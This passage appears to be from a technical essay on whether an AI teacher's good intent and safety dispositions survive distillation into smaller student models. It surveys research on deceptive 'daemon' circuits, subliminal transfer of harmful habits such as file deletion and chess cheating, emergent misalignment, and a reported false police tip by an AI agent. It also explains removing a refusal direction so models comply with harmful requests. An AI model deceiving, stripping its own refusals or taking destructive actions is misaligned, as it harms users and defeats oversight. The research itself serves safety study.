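Christiano explored a more hopeful idea in *Open question* (2018), where he considered whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon". A circuit here is a network of simple logical operations, and a daemon is a system with its own goals that predicts well only because doing so currently serves them. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well. A smaller circuit could presumably skip that reasoning and just predict well, and it would then have no way to decide otherwise later.

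Christiano couldn't prove this. Nobody has a precise definition of a daemon, and its parts might be so entangled, or even encrypted, that no efficient procedure could extract a smaller circuit from it. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger argues that they can be, under certain conditions. For some collections of tasks, such as classifying images using the examples supplied with each task, the smallest circuit may have to learn a solution as it runs. If that learning produces a deceptive solution to even one task, there is also a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. A commenter objected that the smallest circuit would contain the finished solutions and wouldn't need to search for them. Hubinger replied that storing them would make the circuit too large when there are enough tasks, as with finding the minimum of any convex function.

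Students aren't minimal circuits, because engineers fix their size and then train for a low loss. Christiano himself noted that almost all realistic training favours simple programs over those that use the least computation. Still, the argument separates two dangers. A student with little spare computation may be less likely to scheme, because scheming requires it to keep checking whether training is over. An agent that pursues red things doesn't have to check anything, so shrinking it offers no such protection.

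### Good behaviour that depends on weakness

Armstrong objects to the phrase "preserve alignment" because he thinks alignment is usually conditional on what a system can do. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. An agent that moves boxes may be aligned only as long as it can't plan more than 16 moves ahead. Engineers might well ensure that a new student behaves as well as the last one given the same tasks and options. But iterated amplification gives each new student harder tasks and more options, and the good behaviour may not carry over to them.

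Distillation alone usually produces a student weaker than its teacher, and Armstrong doesn't really object to that step. But weakness makes good intent hard to verify. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists. Likewise, a student that has forgotten how to manipulate doctors looks the same in tests as one that has no wish to. The next round combines thousands of copies of the student into a more capable system, which might recover the missing skill.

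In discussion with Armstrong, Christiano accepted a more demanding definition of an aligned system. Such a system takes no unaligned actions, and it also assesses the decisions of more capable systems in a way that keeps them aligned, including in their own assessments. Armstrong agreed that an argument by induction works with this definition but found it far less intuitive. To meet the definition, the student also has to be competent enough to judge systems more capable than itself, and it may have lost some of that competence.

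### Where intent depends on competence

Even a student with perfect intentions needs some skill to act on them. Armstrong asks whether an AI may run over a pigeon while driving somebody to an important meeting. The answer depends on whether the bird is a common city pigeon or the last male of its species, so the AI can't act well without knowing the context. Asking the overseer doesn't remove the need for judgement. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* acknowledges that an aligned system has to weigh how important a question is against how annoying the interruption would be, and that it can get this wrong.

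A commenter on Yudkowsky's critique describes a thought experiment he had discussed with Christiano, in which humans try their hardest to be helpful, corrigible assistants to aliens. The humans might cause a catastrophe because they don't know some detail of alien life. The commenter first found this worrying, then became more hopeful because there seem to be few ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most are easy to recognise. This reassurance covers only the largest disasters, and whether a prescription is lethal depends on the sort of detail that a well-meaning outsider wouldn't know.

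Evidence from current models is suggestive but hard to interpret. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. One of these measures, compliance with developers' written specifications, takes skill as well as willingness. If willingness also grows with capability, a much weaker student might lose some of its teacher's willingness along with its skill.

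The argument could also become true by definition. If every failure to act on good intent counts as incompetence, mistakes of competence can never become mistakes of intent, but the claim is no longer reassuring.

Suppose a student model approves a dangerous dose because it has lost the information that the drug builds up in patients with weak kidneys. This is a failure of competence. If a doctor supplies that information, the model should withdraw its approval, even when nobody will check. But the mistake puts the patient in as much danger as intended harm would, so preserving intent can't be the only aim.

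A second student summarises each patient's history before the doctor decides. It learned to put reassuring facts first, because the teacher's summaries did so and doctors approved them more often. It has no concept of manipulation, and every sentence it writes is true. It may well be aligned by Christiano's definition, since it is trying to inform the doctor. But it doesn't keep the doctor in charge, so in practice it isn't corrigible. Explaining the problem might fix the student if it can understand the explanation, but if it can't, asking about its motives may mean little.

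The hardest case is a student that follows the overseer's words but misses their purpose. Suppose a doctor asks it to flag every dose above the standard limit, and it doesn't flag a dose just below the limit that is dangerous for a patient with weak kidneys. The student may lack the knowledge that the dose is dangerous, or it may have that knowledge but fail to infer that the doctor would want a warning. It may also be capable of both and have learned only to follow the wording. An evaluator can begin to separate these explanations by asking the student whether the dose is safe and what the doctor would want. If it answers both correctly but still gives no warning in its ordinary work, the fault probably lies in its intent. But a small student might also fail to connect two facts that it can state separately, so the evaluator should put both in the prompt and repeat the test.

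### What would test the premises

Engineers could test the premises about storage, loss weight and recognising deception on students of different sizes. The premise about mistakes is partly a matter of definition, but they can still measure whether errors are scattered or lean towards some other goal as students get smaller. Part of the claim about the basin is also testable, though Gillen's objection concerns changes that no test has yet reproduced.

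| Premise | Possible test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Good intent is cheap to store | Find the smallest student that defers properly, in simple and in complex domains | The required size grows as fast as the domain's complexity |
| It has a large loss weight | Compare a well-intentioned student with one trained on a proxy goal, using the same transfer set | Their imitation losses are almost equal |
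| Recognising deception is easier than devising it | At each size, measure how often students detect misleading answers and how often they produce them | Students still mislead people at sizes where they can't detect it |
| Mistakes of competence stay that way | Give the student the facts that it lacked and see whether its errors disappear | It keeps making choices that favour another goal |
| Roughly corrigible systems help to correct themselves | Introduce small flaws in corrigibility and let the student take part in fixing them | It hides the flaws, or they grow |

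A fair comparison of intent with competence also has to account for what the student no longer understands. An evaluator could use choices simple enough for even the smallest student to predict the consequences of each option, and check that it does. If every student can predict the consequences but the smaller ones more often choose against the overseer's wishes, good intent is declining for some reason other than misunderstanding the choice.

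## Experiments on whether a teacher's dispositions reach the student

Researchers have begun to test whether students pick up a teacher's dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies to make the same kind of choice across many situations. Their studies make three comparisons that are easy to confuse.

Suppose a teacher warns about 90% of dangerous prescriptions, and a student warned about 60% before distillation and 70% afterwards. The student has improved by 10 points but is still 20 points below its teacher. The improvement may not have come from the teacher's caution, since any practice with prescriptions might have helped. To test this, an engineer needs a second teacher that is equally skilled but warns about only 50% of dangerous prescriptions. If that teacher's student also ends up at 70%, the teachers' caution made no difference.

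| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A student with its teacher | How much of the teacher's behaviour survived |
| A student with itself before distillation | How the training changed the student, for whatever reason |
| Students of two teachers that differ only in disposition | Whether the disposition passed from teacher to student |

Most students in these experiments started as finished chat models, which their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Almost any further training can weaken that tendency, so comparing a student before and after distillation needs particular care.

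### Two teachers that differ in harm avoidance

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, compared students of paired teachers. The teachers were two versions of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, trained to finish the same 22 statements about difficult decisions in opposite ways. For a statement about an outcome nobody will be able to trace, the harm-avoiding version learned an ending in which it keeps to its usual standard, and the harm-accepting version learned one in which it acts more freely. During training, Tang and Yen also pushed each model's internal activations towards the opposite ending, which forced it to learn its own ending more firmly.

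ManagerBench puts a model in charge of an operation where it must choose between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9% of scenarios and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3%, compared with 50.6% for the original model. The two teachers were almost equally capable, scoring 74.0% and 74.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

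The teachers then answered questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once, and used one correct answer from each teacher. The transfer set contained no harmful requests and no refusals. Tang and Yen trained three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters on these answers. None shared the teacher's base model, and two came from other developers.

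| Harm avoidance (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 35.3 | 14.0 | 24.1 |
| After learning from the original model | 45.6 | 25.1 | 44.7 |
| After learning from the harm-accepting teacher | 31.0 | 18.9 | 28.1 |
| After learning from the harm-avoiding teacher | 58.7 | 34.2 | 51.5 |
| Gap between the last two | 27.7 | 15.2 | 23.5 |

When Tang and Yen repeated the training twice more for the Qwen and Granite students, the gap ranged from 17 to 28 points, always in the expected direction. The teachers were 31.4 points apart. On average over three runs, the Qwen students kept 74% of that difference and the Granite students 62%, while the Ministral students kept 48% in their single run. A student about a quarter of its teacher's size can therefore acquire much of a difference in disposition between teachers.

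Students picked up harmful dispositions as readily as good ones. Students of the harm-accepting teacher scored 6 to 17 points lower on harm avoidance than students of the original model, and students of the harm-avoiding teacher scored 7 to 13 points higher. Some of the added caution was indiscriminate. In scenarios where only property was at risk, the Qwen student of the harm-avoiding teacher took the practical option 85% of the time, down from 93.5% before distillation.

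The table also shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. The Ministral and Granite students of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm more often than they had before distillation. Without the other students to compare against, a researcher might have concluded that this teacher made these students safer.

The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. One teacher avoided harm in 21.2% of scenarios and the other in 48.0%. Their students differed by 13.6 points for Qwen, 6.0 for Ministral and only 0.3 for Granite. Tang and Yen did not find out why, so nobody can yet predict which pairs of teacher and student will pass on a disposition.

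They also gave the students two tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. The choice of teacher had no consistent effect on the results. The two Qwen teachers barely differed on these tests themselves (they complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of HarmBench requests), so there was little difference to pass on. But the results do show that a student can become safer in one way and less safe in another. After learning from the harm-avoiding teacher, the Qwen student avoided harm far more often on ManagerBench, but its compliance with HarmBench requests rose from 12.5% to 22.0%.

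Tang and Yen's experiment shows that a disposition can reach a smaller model through answers unrelated to that disposition. Their students were all about the same size, so the experiment can't show whether a disposition is retained better than competence as student size decreases.

### A signal in 2% of the words

The two teachers gave correct answers to the same questions, so the difference between their students had to come from how the teachers worded those answers. At each position in an answer, Tang and Yen checked which token each teacher assigned the highest probability. The two teachers' top tokens differed at only about 2% of positions, often on ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "hold".

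Tang and Yen then removed those positions from the imitation loss. The gap in harm avoidance fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for the Qwen students and from 23.5 to 9.5 for the Granite students. Removing the same number of random positions did not consistently shrink the gap. The students therefore learned a large part of the disposition from a few words, though some of it must have come from elsewhere.

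Even when other models rewrote the answers to hide the teacher's wording, students of the two teachers differed significantly in all nine combinations of rewriter and student. *Imprinting* also reports a version in which the students wrote the answers and the teachers only scored them, which still left a gap of 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite.

Safety training after distillation helped only partly. Training on pairs of better and worse responses raised harm avoidance from 28% to 66% in the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher, but the student of the original model still scored higher, rising from 45% to 73%. Training students simply to imitate safe responses sharply reduced harm avoidance, to below 8% in all four students trained this way.

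An engineer inspecting the transfer set would have found only correct answers. The engineer would have had to test the teacher's own choices to learn what the students might pick up.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher can pass on a disposition through training text that contains no meaningful sentences. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out everything but the numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on these sequences. After training, the copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often.

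The teacher's preference for owls passed to the student when both came from the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that it did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If two models start with the same parameters, a small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's tends to move its parameters towards the teacher's as well, even if the inputs are unrelated to the preference. The preference is part of the difference between the two sets of parameters, so the student acquires some of it by training on the teacher's numbers.

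Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace most of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Adding a fixed vector to the activations can shift a model's behaviour, and they found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like such a vector. A student trained on the numbers the instructed model generated acquired a similar vector. Reversing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the trait. Different models represent the same concept with different directions, which would explain why the effect rarely passes between them.

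Preferences transfer much more often and more strongly when the teacher and student share a starting point, but they can transfer without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. When the teacher and student were the same 160-million-parameter model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median increase of 35 percentage points in those runs. When they had different initial parameters and a different order of training data, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Between models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, the figures were 18% and 1.9 points.

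A student much smaller than its teacher can't start from the same parameters, so it should inherit less in this way. Iterated amplification may be an exception, because engineers could start the next student from the parameters of the assistant inside the amplified system. That assistant's quirks might then pass on even through answers that never show them. The intentions of the person working with the assistant would have to show in the answers to reach the student.

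Dubiński and colleagues also compared more complex traits, using the same base model for teacher and student. A teacher trained to count letters reached 95.2% accuracy, and a student trained on its answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher, steered to cheat at chess, tried to cheat in every game. A student trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model. Both students closed about half the gap to their teachers. These results don't suggest that dispositions transfer more easily than skills, although the two experiments used different training data and methods.

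### A destructive habit in agents

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts, then had it write plans for safe tasks, such as recording the results of a test. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion and trained students on the rest.

The students then faced ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, where they could either destroy something or choose a reversible action. When teacher and student were both Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the student chose destruction first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Some of this increase came from the style of the training data, which taught students to act immediately. Even students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks chose destruction first in 16.4% of trials. When agents could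 investigate before acting, the effect of style nearly disappeared, but 33.9% of the biased student's episodes still ended with something destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned to choose reversible actions.

The habit also transferred to a smaller model, a Llama student with 3 billion parameters, which chose destruction first in 16.6% of the single-step trials, up from 3.6%. A Qwen student's rate rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5%, but its three training runs gave 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so the average is a poor estimate for any one student.

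A failed transfer reported by Dang and colleagues may be the most relevant result for rare precautions. They trained a teacher to destroy things mainly when a trigger phrase appeared, and its students inherited none of this conditional habit. The teacher had learned the habit less strongly, so the fact that it was conditional may not explain the failure. Dubiński and colleagues did transfer a conditional habit. Their teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name, and the student did so for 23.5% of such prompts and for none with male names. A teacher's caution about weak kidneys is also conditional, and a student could easily inherit a general preference for careful wording without inheriting that caution.

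Gisler, He and Qiu report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that students picked up a teacher's preference from its faithful paraphrases of other people's sentences. The effect was about as strong when those sentences expressed the opposite preference.

### Students that became less safe

Other studies find that distillation makes students less safe. Most of them compare the student with an undistilled model, so they don't measure whether the student kept the teacher's disposition and don't necessarily conflict with *Imprinting*.

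Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested six students of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. They compared each student with an undistilled model of the same size and family. They measured how well the models identified risky content in multiple-choice questions and, in a separate test, counted harmful answers to risky questions.

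| Size of student | Risky content identified, undistilled → distilled (%) | Harmful answers, undistilled → distilled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.5 → 54.4 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| 7 billion | 70.0 → 66.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| 8 billion | 69.2 → 76.5 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| 14 billion | 91.6 → 81.9 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| 32 billion | 87.7 → 82.1 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| 70 billion | 87.4 → 82.6 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

The study concludes that distillation harmed safety, because four of the six students were worse at identifying risky content. But four of the six also gave fewer harmful answers. The students with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters showed both changes, so a model can become worse at recognising risks while behaving more safely.

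The baseline is also doubtful. Zhang, Lei and colleagues compared the students with versions of the models that developers had already trained to follow instructions. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) lists the starting models for the 7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter students without the "Instruct" label that marks such versions. If that is right, those two students never had the safety training that the comparison suggests they lost. DeepSeek-R1 itself had failed on all 50 harmful prompts in an earlier test by other researchers, so an unsafe student may have copied it faithfully.

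In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The students were supposed to copy the teacher's safe behaviour. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts, but Gemma-2-2B's rate of unsafe answers rose after distillation from 5.0% to 21.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rate went from 12.5% to 13.9%, a change that was not statistically significant.

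The smallest student did worst, but the study does not show that it lacked capacity, since it had been much safer before training. About a third of the teacher's responses were "boundary" examples, such as careful discussions of controversial history, which may have taught students to engage with dangerous subjects without teaching them where to stop. When the researchers removed these examples, two of the three students became safer than they had been before distillation. Training also made all three students worse at school maths problems.

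Even the layout of the training text can matter. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into smaller ones from the same families, using ordinary instructions with no safety content. They presented the instructions either as plain text or in a chat format, with markers showing who is speaking. The table gives the rate of compliance with harmful requests on the test where chat-format distillation did the most damage to each student.

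| Compliance with harmful requests (%) | Llama, 3 billion (HarmBench) | Gemma, 2 billion (SORRY-Bench) | Qwen, 3 billion (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.2 | 16.0 | 17.7 |
| Distillation, plain text | 29.8 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| Distillation, chat format | 39.8 | 51.4 | 30.8 |
| Training without a teacher, chat format | 22.5 | 53.2 | 31.9 |

The Gemma and Qwen students lost about as much when they trained without a teacher, so distillation was probably not the main cause. Each student was the same size in every row, so storage can't explain the difference between formats.

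Budathoki and colleagues' results fit poorly with their explanation, which blames the format that the student sees. Gemma's compliance rate was 18.3% when only the student used the chat format and 16.9% when only the teacher did. The large increase appeared only when both used it, and Llama's results also show the greatest harm in that case.

A student's earlier training can also limit how much safety it learns from a teacher. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained students on safety reasoning from teachers of various sizes. Larger teachers gave safer responses but did not reliably produce safer students. The students retained some unsafe behaviour from their base models, and their unsafe responses resembled the base models' behaviour more closely than their safe responses did. When Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight responses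 and picked the one whose internal representation was least like the base model's, successful attacks fell by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test.

### Refusal inside the model

The argument that good intent survives limited capacity assumes that it is cheap to store. Refusal offers a partial test, because researchers can look for it inside a model. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), averaged a model's activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones, and took the difference as the refusal direction. If **r** is that direction, scaled to length 1, they could remove it from any activation vector **x** by computing

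**x**′ = **x** − (**x**·**r**)**r**.

After this change, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions mostly complied. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions.

Such a direction consists of 4,096 numbers in a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, storing it would take roughly 8,000 bits, which is tiny for a model that holds billions of bits. But this estimate covers only the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. The model also has to recognise the harm, which may require a great deal of knowledge.

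Recognising harm and refusing seem to be separate inside models. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes earlier work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful after an attack had stopped it from refusing. Refusal may also take several forms inside models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including those for safety reasons and those made because the model lacks an ability. Each category had its own direction, though the directions shared a common core.

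Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed a refusal direction from four reasoning models, three of which were distilled students. The models complied more often, but the method worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal was apparently more entangled with the reasoning models' other abilities.

The first sentence of one distilled student's written reasoning often determined whether it refused a harmful question. The student tended to refuse if that sentence described the question as something another person was asking, and to comply if it treated the question as a puzzle to work out. Another student of the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, responded to these openings in a broadly similar way. Both students may have learned from the teacher which openings lead to a refusal, without learning to judge the harm.

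Small models refuse less. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, report that Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters gave harmful responses to 68%, 53% and 38% of HarmBench prompts. But the models could apparently recover some of the missing safety without a teacher. The researchers told each model that certain prompts were harmful and that it should refuse, saved the safe responses, and trained the model on them without that instruction. The smallest model's rate of harmful responses fell to 40%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 5.2% to 6.4%. It therefore had enough capacity to distinguish many harmful requests from harmless ones and act on the difference, though some of that ability may have come from the new training.

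A probe of a model's activations can also find a disposition that its behaviour doesn't show. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls along a chain of students. Without the usual system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation, the last students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every test prompt. Adding the shift from one of these students to the untouched base model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. A student might likewise keep a trace of good intent but no longer act on it, so finding a disposition in a model's activations doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

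### Whether good behaviour spreads

If intent is a compact feature that many behaviours share, changing it in one area should affect others. This happens with bad behaviour in emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as broad but uneven.

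Evidence from small models is mixed. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. They also produced it in a larger model with a single rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest possible changes to a layer's weights. This suggests that a very small change to the weights can broadly change a model's character. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters, and it was generally more severe in larger models. Stopping training early usually prevented it while preserving over 90% of the performance on the intended task.

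The two results are compatible if small models can develop the effect under favourable conditions but usually don't. That would be reassuring about bad training data, since a small student could learn a fault from it without becoming generally malicious. But the student might also learn a precaution from good training data without becoming generally careful, which would be worrying.

Anthropic's research on its own models shows that good behaviour can carry over to new situations, depending on how engineers teach it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero on one test that put them in fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on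 cases like those in the test raised scores on that test but not on separate audits.

Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, was less optimistic, reporting that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' results, since their most direct training also generalized poorly. For distillation, the two reports suggest that a teacher's reasons may be worth including in the transfer set along with its decisions, because a student trained only on the decisions has to infer the principle behind them. Neither report includes a test of this on a smaller student, which might lack the capacity to apply the reasons.

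### A small model in use

Anthropic reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025, misbehaved less often overall in the company's automated alignment tests than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. A smaller commercial model is therefore not necessarily less aligned, at least by that measure.

In October 2026, however, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, for example, Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. The report covers other Claude models too, so the incident doesn't show that Haiku's size caused it. Haiku may not have understood that the website was real, which would be a failure of competence, or it may have understood and submitted the tip anyway.

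The tests and the incident can't show what Haiku kept from a teacher. If Haiku's training lineage isn't public, outsiders can't tell whether it learned from a larger Claude model, so they have no teacher to compare it with. Two models from the same company may also behave alike because they had similar safety training, even if neither learned from the other.

A good score on refusal tests would have been weak evidence about the risk of a false tip. Those tests measure how a model responds to harmful requests, but an agent can do harm during an ordinary task that it has no reason to refuse.

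## What a low average imitation loss proves about rare inputs

The imitation loss covers every input in the transfer set, not only the situations that designers of refusal tests thought of. A low loss therefore limits how often a student can do something that its teacher never does. Engineers can calculate this limit exactly, but it is usually too weak to be useful for rare inputs.

### From the loss to the chance of a bad answer

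Suppose the teacher never gives a bad answer to a certain input, and the KL divergence from teacher to student on that input is *k* nats. If the student gives the bad answers a total probability of *b*, it has only 1 − *b* left for the good ones, which have all of the teacher's probability. The divergence is smallest when the student divides this remainder in the same proportions as the teacher. Every good answer then has 1 − *b* times the teacher's probability, and the divergence is −ln(1 − *b*). Since *k* can't be smaller than that,

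*b* ≤ 1 − e^(−*k*) ≤ *k*.

If the teacher never gives a bad answer, a divergence of 0.01 nats limits the student's bad answers to 1%, while 1 nat allows up to 63%. If the teacher gives a bad answer once in a thousand times, the limit at 0.01 nats rises to about 1.35%.

Engineers usually know only the average divergence, ε. Suppose patients with weak kidneys make up a fraction *p* of the inputs. A divergence is never negative, so good imitation elsewhere can't cancel out bad imitation on these patients. In the worst case they account for the entire loss, and their average divergence is ε/*p*. The student's average chance of a bad answer on them is therefore at most

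ε/*p*.

With ε = 0.01 and *p* = 10⁻⁴, the bound ε/*p* is 100, or 10,000%. No probability can exceed 100%, so the bound rules nothing out. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% on these patients, engineers would need a loss of 10⁻⁶ nats, ten thousand times lower. The limits in this table use the slightly tighter bound 1 − e^(−ε/*p*).

| Share of inputs | Limit on bad answers when ε = 0.01 | ε needed for a 1% limit |
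|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1% | 10⁻² |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in a million | None | 10⁻⁸ |

No proof could tighten this bound much, because a student that bad is possible. A student could copy its teacher perfectly on everyone else but give the kidney warning a probability of only 1%. Its loss would be 4.6 nats on each kidney patient but only 0.00046 nats on average. It would miss 99% of the warnings with an average loss less than 5% of 0.01 nats.

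Engineers who can collect kidney cases can measure the divergence on them separately. If it averages 0.01 nats on those cases, at most 1% of the answers to them are bad, however rare the cases are. This works only for kinds of input that somebody has thought to collect.

### Long answers and vacuous bounds

Engineers usually report a language model's loss per token, and the divergences at each token add up over a text written by the teacher. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a divergence of 5 nats, which limits the share of bad answers only to 99.3%, even averaged over all inputs. A 1% limit would require 0.00002 nats per token, or two billionths of a nat per token if it has to hold for a group that makes up one input in 10,000.

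Closely matching every token doesn't fully solve the problem. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) shows how a per-token limit on the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's compounds over a sequence. If the student never makes a token more than 1% likelier than the teacher does, it can still make a particular 500-token answer about 145 times as likely.

A vacuous bound isn't evidence that the student fails. Much of the divergence may come from harmless differences in wording, such as "take with food" instead of "take with a meal". *The Coverage Principle* (2025) describes a task on which the divergence over whole sequences was large and grew with their length, but the model still produced good answers often enough for engineers to get one by generating several and picking the best. Students can also generalise to inputs they never trained on, as Hinton and colleagues' student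 did with handwritten threes. Engineers can't tell from a loss of 0.01 whether a student warns about every kidney patient or almost none.

### Why more data cannot rescue the bound

With enough examples, training can find the best student of a given size. If that student lacks the capacity to copy its teacher fully, its loss will stay above zero no matter how many more examples it gets. Likewise, in the scaling formula that Busbridge and colleagues fitted, more data removes only the data term and leaves the student-size term.

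If the lowest loss a student can reach is 0.001 nats, the ε/*p* bound can guarantee a 1% limit only for groups that make up at least a tenth of the inputs. A larger student could reach a lower loss, but guaranteeing a 1% limit for a group that makes up one in a million inputs would still require a loss of 10⁻⁸ nats.

### Errors that build up over a task

A student that acts over many steps partly determines its own later inputs. If a student model learning to drive drifts towards the edge of the road, it sees a view that its careful teacher rarely saw. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors can therefore compound, and their bound on the resulting harm grows with the square of the number of steps.

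Suppose the teacher always takes one correct action, and the student picks a different one 0.1% of the time in situations the teacher reaches. The chance that the student has made a mistake by step *t* is at most 0.001*t*. After its first mistake, the student may be in a situation the teacher never reached, and every later action could be wrong. Over 100 steps, the student could therefore take up to about 5 wrong actions on average, compared with 0.1 if it could always recover immediately. Over 1,000 steps, it could take up to about 500.

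*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this growth without further assumptions, even if it can question the expert during training. Ross and Bagnell did get better results on a racing game and Mario Bros. by gradually handing control from the expert to the student, so that the student also learned from situations it had caused.

A more favourable result applies to log loss, the usual loss for language models, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's actual output. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, build on a proof by Foster and colleagues from 2024. It assumes that the student can represent its teacher exactly. After training on *n* sequences, the student then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

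*D*² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/*n*.

|Π| is the number of different behaviours that the student could represent. *D* is the Hellinger distance between the two systems, whose square is the sum of (√*P* − √*Q*)² over all possible sequences, where *P* is the teacher's probability for a sequence and *Q* the student's. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula.

This is compatible with the squared growth. The older bound counts every wrong action, so more errors can add up over a longer task. It also allows the right behaviour to differ at each step, so the student has more to learn when the task is longer. In Foster and colleagues' result, the whole sequence is scored on a fixed scale, and |Π| stays manageable if the student uses the same parameters at every step.

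Even this guarantee is weak for rare inputs. If the teacher never gives a bad answer, every bad answer adds its full probability under the student to *D*², so the bad-answer rate on a group that makes up a fraction *p* of inputs is at most *D*²/*p*. A student that stores *M* bits can represent up to 2^*M* behaviours. To guarantee a bad-answer rate of at most 1% on a group that makes up one in 10,000 inputs, the formula requires about 1.4 million training sequences for every bit the student can store.

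### When the student cannot represent its teacher

A student with too little capacity doesn't meet the assumption behind that result. Rohatgi and colleagues call this misspecification and give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. They prove that the length of the task can then matter again. In some cases, a student of the available size could have a squared distance of only *e* from the teacher, but training with log loss produces one whose squared distance is roughly *e* times the number of tokens, capped at the maximum possible distance. With *e* = 0.0001 and 500 tokens, the trained student's squared distance is about 0.05.

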